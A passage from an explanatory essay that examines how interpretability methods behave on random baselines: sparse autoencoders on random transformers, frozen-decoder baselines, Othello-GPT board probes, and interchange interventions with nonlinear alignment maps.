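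Some of the descriptions are odd. One latent from the fully random version of the largest model has the description "Polite expressions of gratitude". Its five example passages contain words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez", which share the letters "cou" and have nothing to do with gratitude. The description still scored 0.946. The latent may also have been active on thanks in passages that the appendix leaves out, or the scoring model may have found the right passages without relying on the description. Either way, a high score does not guarantee that a person would accept the description after looking at the examples.

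Heap and colleagues also compared standard measures of reconstruction, including explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder captures. Here too, the random versions were closer to the trained model than to the control. Another measure is how much worse the model predicts text when its activations are replaced with their reconstruction. This measure makes sense only for the trained model, because a random model predicts text very badly either way.

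### Why random transformers have latents that people can describe

Text is sparse from the start, because each position holds only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens. If every token has its own vector, an autoencoder can dedicate a latent to "vegetables", and a language model can easily describe that latent.

Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show why random layers need not destroy this structure. Let $z$ be a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and suppose the input to a layer is

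$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, and researchers say that the features are in superposition. If the layer multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying $x$ by $W$ changes the directions of the features but not which ones are active. An autoencoder that could find the features in $x$ therefore has a good chance of finding them in $Wx$, whether $W$ is trained or random. Probes can tag words from an untrained LSTM for a closely related reason.

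Real layers also apply non-linear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with one hidden layer. They made artificial inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. For comparison, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They trained autoencoders on the network's inputs and outputs and measured how sparse each autoencoder's code was at a given accuracy.

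The autoencoders encoded inputs made from artificial features much more sparsely than inputs made of noise. But the random network's outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely when its inputs were noise as when they were made from artificial features, so the network seems to have created some sparse structure itself. When Heap and colleagues passed GloVe, an older set of trained word vectors, through a random network, the outputs were also easier to encode sparsely than the original vectors.

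The high scores may arise because random layers preserve the sparsity of text or because they add to it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. In their control, they pass noise through a full transformer with trained layers, and the latents score at chance. This suggests that sparse structure made from noise would not be enough by itself to produce high scores, though it doesn't test random layers directly. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could describe a latent in terms of the text if its activations don't depend consistently on the text.

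The score also seems to have little to do with training, since the control has trained weights and scores about 0.5, while a network with no trained weights scores above 0.8. In all the high-scoring versions, each token always enters the network as the same vector.

### Single tokens and more abstract latents

Heap and colleagues suspected that trained and random models have different kinds of latents even when the scores are similar. To test this, they measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, across the passages that activate it most. The token entropy is

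$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

This is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. For the same latents from the largest model as before, the averages are:

| Version | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings too | 0.11 | 0.07 |
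| Step-0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy rises with depth in the trained model, but in the random versions, latents stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. At layer 28 of one random version, a latent for the ampersand had an entropy of 0 and a perfect score of 1. At layer 16 of the trained model, a latent that was active on many different identifying numbers, such as house numbers in addresses, had an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.957.

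The second kind of latent is much better evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against score and found that in the random versions, descriptions became less accurate as a latent's activity spread over more tokens. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and a high score. Four of the appendix's 16 latents from the trained model have an entropy of at least 0.4 and a score of at least 0.8, but none of the 48 from the random versions do, and none from the control. These cut-offs are arbitrary and happen to suit this small sample, so they would need checking on new latents before being used as a test. But combining the two measures looks promising, because it separates the trained model from the random versions, which the score alone doesn't do.

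Entropy has to be read alongside the score, because high entropy alone doesn't show learning. The control has high entropy throughout because its latents are active on an arbitrary mixture of words. Low entropy doesn't rule out learning either. One latent at layer 8 of the trained model was active on "you", mostly in passages that give the reader advice. If it ignores "you" in other kinds of text, it depends on something about the context, but its entropy of 0.057 makes it look like a latent for a single word. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a latent is.

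The paper concludes that autoencoders found the more complex latents only in the trained transformers, and that average scores hide this difference. The published version calls the usual metrics useful but insufficient, and recommends routine comparisons with random models and better measures of abstractness.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and on a version of it with random weights, and found the random model's latents much less interpretable. Many were active on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active within recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, but on parts that seemed arbitrary to the researchers. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

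Although their main conclusions differ, both experiments found many single-token latents in random networks and richer latents only in trained ones. Whether the average score separates trained from random networks depends on how many latents are single-token and how highly those latents score. A test that gives full marks to a latent for "file" will favour a network with many such latents. Bricken and colleagues also used a different model and different autoencoders, so it isn't possible to say how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

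### Training the autoencoder with random parts

Experiments on untrained networks show what an autoencoder finds when the language model has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested how well an autoencoder scores on a trained model when parts of the autoencoder are random. They mainly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, and trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens.

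Each latent has two sets of weights. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder vector is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction when it is. Researchers often treat the decoder vector as the feature itself, for example by adding it to the activations to steer the model. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random decoder vectors that never change. The encoder trains as usual.
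- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights that never change. The decoder trains as usual, and so do the thresholds that a latent's input must exceed to activate it.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random decoder vectors, which may move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting vector stays at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

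Korznikov and colleagues compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. To test interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each autoencoder and then predict which of 100 passages would activate each latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. For sparse probing, they found the single latent that best distinguished examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a probe on that latent alone; guessing would again give 0.5.

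The causal editing test replaces some of the latent values for one word with those for another. If values for "Tokyo" replace those for "Paris", the model might output that Paris is in Japan. A good edit changes the country but leaves other facts alone, so the model still outputs that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others unchanged.

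The baselines scored close to the fully trained autoencoder on the main tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, averaged over three random seeds except in the rows for caps of 0.90 and 0.95. The second column shows how closely a decoder vector can approach a target perpendicular to its starting direction.

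| Autoencoder | Highest cosine with target | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cap 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cap 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cap 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
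| Frozen decoder, matched to activations | 0 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 1 | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it leaves a lot of room. Let $u$ be a decoder vector's random starting direction and $t$ a target direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The vector

$$d = 0.8u + 0.6t$$

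also has length 1. Its cosine with $u$ is 0.8, so the cap allows it, and its cosine with $t$ is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.6 is about 29 times as large, and a vector would essentially never get there by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can align exactly with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the soft-frozen autoencoder must work by combining almost fixed random directions with "vanishingly small adjustments". The calculation shows that exact alignment is practically impossible, but it doesn't show that the adjustments are small, because a vector at the edge of the cap has moved by 63 percent of its length, and 36 percent of its squared length lies in a direction learned in training.

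Several latents together can also match a target direction more closely than any one of them does. Suppose ten latents are active at once, each with a component of 0.6 along the same target and 0.8 along its own random direction. The components along the target add up to 6, while the random ones mostly point different ways and add up to about $0.8\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$. The sum then has a cosine of about 0.92 with the target. The cap would not prevent the soft-frozen autoencoder from doing this, but nobody has shown that it does.

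The fully frozen decoders are a better test of what random directions can do, and they scored only 0.55 to 0.56 on causal editing, against 0.72 for the fully trained autoencoder. Letting the vectors move slightly, with a cap of 0.95, raised the score to 0.681, which closes about three quarters of the gap between the uniform frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder. The causal-editing result therefore depends on the part of the decoder that isn't random.

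A score of 0.55 is only slightly above the roughly 0.5 that an edit that did nothing would get, since it would never change the intended fact but would always leave the others alone. One frozen autoencoder on another model, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.485 on causal editing even though it explained none of the variance and its latents probed at exactly chance. The frozen decoders on Gemma exceeded 0.5 by about a quarter as much as the fully trained autoencoder did.

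The same floor affects other comparisons. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored only 0.512 on causal editing, while the frozen ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, the trained autoencoder scored 0.533 and the frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52. The frozen autoencoders come close to the trained ones in these cases, but the trained ones hardly succeeded at the task.

One of the frozen random decoders already contains some information about what the language model learned. In the version labelled "matched to activations", Korznikov and colleagues drew the decoder vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's real activations, so the vectors tend to point in directions along which the activations vary most. This version explained 57 percent of the variance, compared with 43 percent for uniform random directions. It is still a fair test of whether the autoencoder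 needs to learn individual directions.

### When a latent is active

The objection to the soft-frozen decoder does not explain the sparse-probing results. The fully frozen decoders scored 0.67 and 0.69, slightly better than the soft-frozen one and not far below the fully trained one, which scored 0.72. But their encoders were trained, and the encoder determines when a latent is active. Sparse probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active. An autoencoder with random decoder vectors can still learn to activate a latent on expressions of time, for example, and that latent will then deserve a good score.

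For these two tests, the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline, because each of its latents responds to a random direction in the activations. It did clearly worse, scoring 0.638 on sparse probing. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The headline comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 therefore does not show that latents with random patterns of activity are nearly as interpretable as learned ones.

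The frozen encoder still did better than guessing, which is unsurprising. Its activations come from a trained language model, which may well represent sentiment or programming languages in ways that many directions partly capture. Sparse probing also chooses the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will match a concept by chance.

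Training the thresholds also matters for a fair comparison. An earlier post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), explains that many vectors have a small positive component along any given direction because of interference from other features. Without a threshold, a latent for that direction would be active on a lot of irrelevant text. A learned dictionary could then beat random directions just because it filters out weak activity. The frozen encoder has trained thresholds, so a lack of filtering can't explain its lower scores.

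Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance, using three random seeds for each autoencoder. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the frozen ones at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at sparse probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. Their abstract's claim that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is therefore too strong. The other 19 comparisons on probing and editing don't establish equality, because a test with three seeds can easily miss a real difference.

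Still, if the decoder vectors can be random with little effect on sparse probing, a good probing score is weak evidence that those vectors are the directions the language model uses. This matters to anyone who picks a latent for its description and then steers the model with its decoder vector, but much less to someone who only wants to detect a topic in the text. The experiment doesn't test whether the language model learned the topic, because Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model throughout.

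### Recovering features that researchers put there

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an autoencoder against, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations. They made these from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave the autoencoders matching settings of 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder vector was close to its direction.

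In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all explained about 71 percent of the variance:

| Type | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The autoencoders recovered mostly the common features. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, though it explained about 67 percent of the variance.

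A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when its directions are wrong. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, unrelated to the true features, the best match for any activation vector will have a cosine of about 0.33, so subtracting that component removes about 11 percent of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the best match for what remains, removes about 90 percent. An encoder cannot search this way, because it has to choose all its latents in one step, but the calculation shows that explaining 71 percent of the variance does not require finding the true features. For the dictionary on Gemma, which has 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time, the same procedure with random directions would remove about 70 percent.

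The test is artificial in that its features are active independently of each other, while words and topics in real text tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder vector was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

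Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, so their results on random transformers do not come from a type that did badly on the artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the fully trained one on Gemma, and they concluded that TopK's advantage on the artificial data was specific to that simplified setup. This doesn't follow, because if the standard tests can't show whether an autoencoder has recovered the true features, similar scores are no evidence that TopK failed to recover them on Gemma.

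## Board-state probes in game-playing models

Probes are sometimes far less accurate on an untrained network than on a trained one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used probes to read the board position from its activations. At the best layer, the probes got 1.7 percent of squares wrong. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe got at least 25 percent wrong.

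In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves (the synthetic model) and another on games between human players, from a collection of about 140,000 (the championship model). The synthetic model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, the championship model's 5.17 percent, and an untrained model's 93.29 percent.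 To test for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to argue that a game-playing model keeps track of the board. In the analogy, something keeps calling out legal moves in your game, and you then find two sorts of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the position exactly. You would conclude that whatever is calling out the moves has been following the game. This is a good no-miracles argument because anyone can see that the seeds match the board. But to find a match in a model's activations, a researcher first has to train a probe on many labelled positions, so we need to know what the same procedure would find in a random network.

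### Error rates with and without training

The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53 percent of the time. The table shows the lowest error rate, in percent, at any of the eight layers:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship model | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Synthetic model | 20.4 | 1.7 |

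With linear probes, training seems to make little difference. Switching to a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer lowers the error rate by 18.7 points on the synthetic model but only 1.3 points on the random one, so the probe's flexibility alone can't explain its success. On a 64-square board, the nonlinear probe makes about one mistake with the synthetic model and 16 with the random one.

The networks also differ in how the nonlinear probe's error rate changes with depth. In the synthetic model, it falls from 11.3 percent after the first layer to 1.7 percent after the seventh, then rises to 4.6 percent after the last. In the random network, it rises from 25.5 to 26.4 percent. We would expect this if the trained layers compute the board state in stages, while the random layers only pass on a record of the moves that degrades with depth.

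### Looking up and computing

A probe can find most words' parts of speech by memorizing each word's usual tag, which is why grammar probes do so well on random encoders. Whether a square is empty is similarly simple to determine. The four central squares are never empty. Any other square is empty until someone plays there, so the probe only has to check whether that move is in the list.

The colour of a disc, by contrast, can change without anyone playing on its square. At the start of the game, D5 holds a white disc. If Black opens with C5, the disc on D5 turns black. If White replies with C6, it turns white again, but if White replies with E6, it stays black. Later in the game, a disc may have changed colour several times, and each change depended on the colours of other discs at that moment. A probe can't memorize the answer for each history, because histories hardly ever repeat after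 the first few moves.

A random network may well preserve enough information about the moves for a sufficiently powerful probe to compute the board, but Li and colleagues' probes evidently could not do this with the data they had. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on about 73.5 percent of squares (the 47 percent that are empty plus half of the rest). The best probe on the random network was right on 74.6 percent, so it could have identified the empty squares and learned almost nothing about colours. In the synthetic model, the probe got about 97 percent of the discs right even if all its mistakes were on occupied squares.

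Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately simple lookups from the move list can predict the board without a language model. He trained classifiers on whether anyone had played on a square, which player had, and how long ago. These facts describe the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. The best classifier was right on 80 percent of squares, which is better than any of Li and colleagues' probes on the random network and about as accurate as their best linear probe on the trained one. It was right on only 64 percent of occupied squares, so there is a lot left for a network to compute.

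### Why an error rate is not a false-positive rate

The random network's error rate of 25.4 percent is the share of squares that a probe gets wrong on that one network. It is not the method's false-positive rate, which is the share of networks that pass the test even though training did not put the board there. The false-positive rate depends on the threshold for passing. If the error rate must be below 30 percent, the random network passes at every layer with both kinds of probe, but if it must be below 10 percent, the network fails at every layer.

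One random network's failure is too small a sample to show that the false-positive rate is low. Even if ten independent random networks all failed, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Testing eight layers of the same network doesn't help much, because the layers are not independent. The size of the gap helps more, because another random network would have to do about 15 points better to pass the 10 percent threshold, and this one's nonlinear error rate varied by only one point between layers. There is no obvious reason why a different random seed would improve the result that much.

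The false-positive rate for random networks is therefore probably very low. If it is 1 percent, and 90 percent of networks that had learned the board would pass, then a pass raises a 10 percent prior probability that a network has learned the board to about 91 percent.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes did badly because Li and colleagues labelled the discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, linear probes on the synthetic model were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with 75.0 percent for black and white.

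To see why this matters, let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $\tau$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc is then

$$c = m\tau$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add $m$ and $\tau$ but can't multiply them. Since black discs are "mine" on about half of the turns and "yours" on the other half, $m$ alone tells the probe almost nothing about colour. A nonlinear probe can calculate the product, which would explain why Li and colleagues needed one.

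*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the model. The linear result also eases this concern, because a linear probe is much less able to do that computation. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes with the same labels also work on models trained on variants of Othello, though less well on models trained on more than one variant.

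Nanda and colleagues' own baseline makes the effect of training look too large. They report accuracy of only 34 to 37 percent for a linear probe on a random network, whereas Li and colleagues' figures imply 71 to 73 percent. A probe that always answered "empty" would score 47 percent, so the lower figures probably come from how Nanda and colleagues fitted or scored the probe. Garg's classifiers give a more demanding comparison. For "mine" and "yours", the best one reached 81 percent without working out any changes of colour, and Garg's linear probe on the trained model reached 98.6 percent. He measures what the model adds as

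$$U = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

where $a$ is the probe's accuracy and $f$ is the accuracy available from the simple facts. Here $U$ is 0.92, so the probe recovers 92 percent of what those facts leave out. As Garg notes, a classifier with some rules of thumb about changes of colour would do better than 81 percent and so lower this figure.

### Changing the board inside the model

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the board to choose its moves. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour, then let the model continue. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer because the model otherwise tended to restore the original colour. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the model's top $N$ predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

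Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorized which moves to make on those boards, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on the information the probe found.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it made the model's predictions fit a board on which the disc had not changed colour, though less reliably, reducing the average from 1.69 to 0.49.

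### Sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello

The gap between trained and random networks also appears with sparse autoencoders. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained them on the synthetic Othello model, on a chess model trained on 16 million human games, and on versions of both with random weights. They checked the latents against a list of facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", instead of asking whether people could describe the latents.

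One of their scores, coverage, finds the latent that best matches each fact and averages how good the matches are. The other, reconstruction, uses only latents that indicate some fact correctly at least 95 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues selected these latents on 1,000 games and used them to fill in the boards of another 1,000. The table shows the best scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
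|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores are better evidence than the coverage scores. A given Othello square holds a black disc in roughly a quarter of positions, and a white disc about as often. A latent that was always active would therefore get a coverage score of about 0.4 without tracking anything, but it would fail the 95 percent requirement for reconstruction.

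Karvonen and colleagues also found many latents for surface features of the input, such as particular tokens. Such latents can get high interpretability scores even in untrained language models, but the board reconstruction metric counts them only if they indicate which pieces are where. The metric also ignores empty squares, the easiest part of the board to look up.

### Whether the board is a world model

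Li and colleagues describe the board representation inside Othello-GPT as a world model. A critic can accept that training produced this representation and still doubt that it is a world model. Different move sequences can lead to the same position, and a coherent model of the game should treat them alike. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which the model trained on championship games failed this test. It would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The model trained on synthetic games did not have these problems.

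Cao and colleagues conclude from this that a model can predict legal moves, and its board can be decoded nearly perfectly, while it is probably just memorizing statistics of move sequences. The championship model is a poor example of that, because Li and colleagues' best probe still got 9.4 percent of its squares wrong, or about six per board. But its error rate was 16 percentage points below the random network's, and it would pass the 10 percent threshold. A large gap between a trained and a random network can therefore show that the model learned a good deal about the board in training without showing that it treats the board consistently.

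*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for consistency in another way. The researchers trained models further on small sets of move sequences paired with randomly generated outputs, then examined the models' outputs for new sequences. A model that relied on the board should give matching outputs for sequences that lead to the same position. Models that had played almost entirely legal Othello did not do this reliably, and the paper concludes that they don't use the board as a starting point for new tasks. This result shows a limit on what the models carry over to other tasks, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from edited activations that the synthetic model uses the board to predict moves.

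Another objection is that the model may rely on a large collection of local rules. In 2024, researchers who traced parts of the synthetic model's calculation found one that roughly counts B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in how the model picks moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it can't always be working out the whole board first. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty.

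Even in late positions, however, editing the board changed the model's predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The local rules may also be the best the architecture can do. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, and the model has eight. A collection of rules that produces the right colour for nearly every disc still computes the board, so the claim that the model learned the board doesn't require a single general procedure. Whether to call the collection a world model depends on whether that term requires one.

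Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, claim considerably stronger evidence for a world model. They trained seven language models on Othello and could align one model's activations with another's, in some cases with up to 99 percent accuracy and without matched examples. This suggests that different models learn similar representations, but the representations might be similar because all the models read the same moves. Aligning untrained versions of the models would help show how much of the similarity comes from learning the game.

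The tests of play give the hypothesis less support. After training on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time when predicting one move, but the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when the models had to produce two in a row. If a model accurately updated its representation of the board after its own first move, the second move should be about as easy as the first.

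## Causal tests that random networks can pass

Probes and interpretability scores measure what people can read from a network's activations, and the untrained encoders showed how easy that reading can be. Causal tests look harder to pass by accident. If an explanation correctly predicts how the output will change when someone alters the activations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were false. Much of the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board consists of such predictions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi require successful interventions before inferring that an explanation is faithful.

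How remarkable the coincidence would be depends on how the researchers chose which activations to alter. In one popular method, they train a function to find alterations that make the test succeed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that if this function is flexible enough, the test succeeds even on random networks.

### An interchange intervention, step by step

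Suppose a network receives four letters and has to answer yes if the first two letters match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The answer is yes for AABB and ABCD but no for AABC. Sutter and colleagues use a version of this task with short vectors in place of letters. One algorithm computes $L$, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, computes $R$ the same way for the second pair, and answers yes if $L = R$.

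An interchange intervention tests whether something in the network plays the role of $L$. It uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the base, AABC. Here $L = 1$ and $R = 0$, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on the source, DEFF. Here $L = 0$ and $R = 1$, so the answer is no again.
3. Run it on the base once more, but replace $L$ with its value from the source. Now $L$ and $R$ are both 0, so the answer is yes.
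4. Do the same to the network. Record the activations that supposedly hold $L$ while it processes DEFF, paste them in while it processes AABC, and see whether it answers yes.

The prediction is fairly bold, because neither input produces a yes by itself. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the altered network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm. Guessing would score about 50 percent here if the two answers are equally common.

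The network may not keep $L$ in neurons of its own. Imagine a layer with two neurons whose activations are $h_1 = L + R$ and $h_2 = L - R$. Pasting in either neuron alone gives the wrong result, but the sum $h_1 + h_2$ is always $2L$ and the difference $h_1 - h_2$ is always $2R$. A researcher can therefore convert the activations to sums and differences, swap the sum, and convert back:

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Difference |
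|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AABC | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Source, DEFF | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has exactly the activations that the network would have if neither pair matched. The conversion is called an alignment map. In general, it is an invertible function $\phi$ from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to a variable of the algorithm.

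To find a map, researchers often use distributed alignment search. They fix the algorithm and the number of coordinates for each variable, leave the network's weights unchanged, and train $\phi$ by gradient descent so that the altered network gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. They then measure accuracy on held-out interventions. The method applies causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present the theory as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

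### What an unrestricted map can do

The theory doesn't require $\phi$ to be as simple as a sum and a difference. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task passes the test perfectly on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
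- At every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one if one ignores rounding. None of the five concerns how the network solves the task, so two algorithms that work in quite different ways will both pass.

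The proof constructs a map in which each coordinate, by itself, identifies the entire input. Suppose the researcher swaps the coordinate for $L$ from DEFF into AABC. No single input would produce the resulting combination, and it identifies both the source and the base, which is enough to work out that the algorithm would answer yes. To finish the intervention, the map has to convert the combination back into activations. Because the combination never arises naturally, the map can convert it into any activations not already in use, and the construction uses ones that make the network answer yes. In effect, the map is a lookup table with an entry for every combination of inputs, and the network needn't contain anything that corresponds to $L$.

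Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and they note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a limited number of examples would find such a map. The theorem also doesn't apply to random networks, which fail the fifth condition. A map can't correct the answers a network gives when nobody intervenes. But whenever an intervention combines two different inputs, the same trick can be used on a random network, which is a reason to expect high accuracy there too. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in practice.

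### Networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest assigns individual neurons to each variable. The second is linear and can rotate or reflect the activations. Most work with distributed alignment search assumes this kind of map. The third is a nonlinear, invertible network, which they made more or less flexible by changing its size.

The first experiments used small three-layer networks, which answered more than 99 percent of inputs in the pairs task correctly after training. With a linear map, the accuracy for the algorithm that computes $L$ and $R$ dropped substantially in the third layer. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop with the linear map does not establish that the network has finished using the two variables by the third layer.

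The second task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were in the park. Ben gave the ball to". The algorithm has one variable, whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the models with 160 million and 410 million learned the task.

| Task and network | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
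|---|---|---|
| Pairs, random network | Lower than after training | Over 80% |
| Pairs, trained network | Drops in the third layer | Near-perfect in all layers |
| Names, random Pythia-410M | Well short of perfect | Near-perfect |
| Names, trained Pythia-410M | Close to perfect | Near-perfect |

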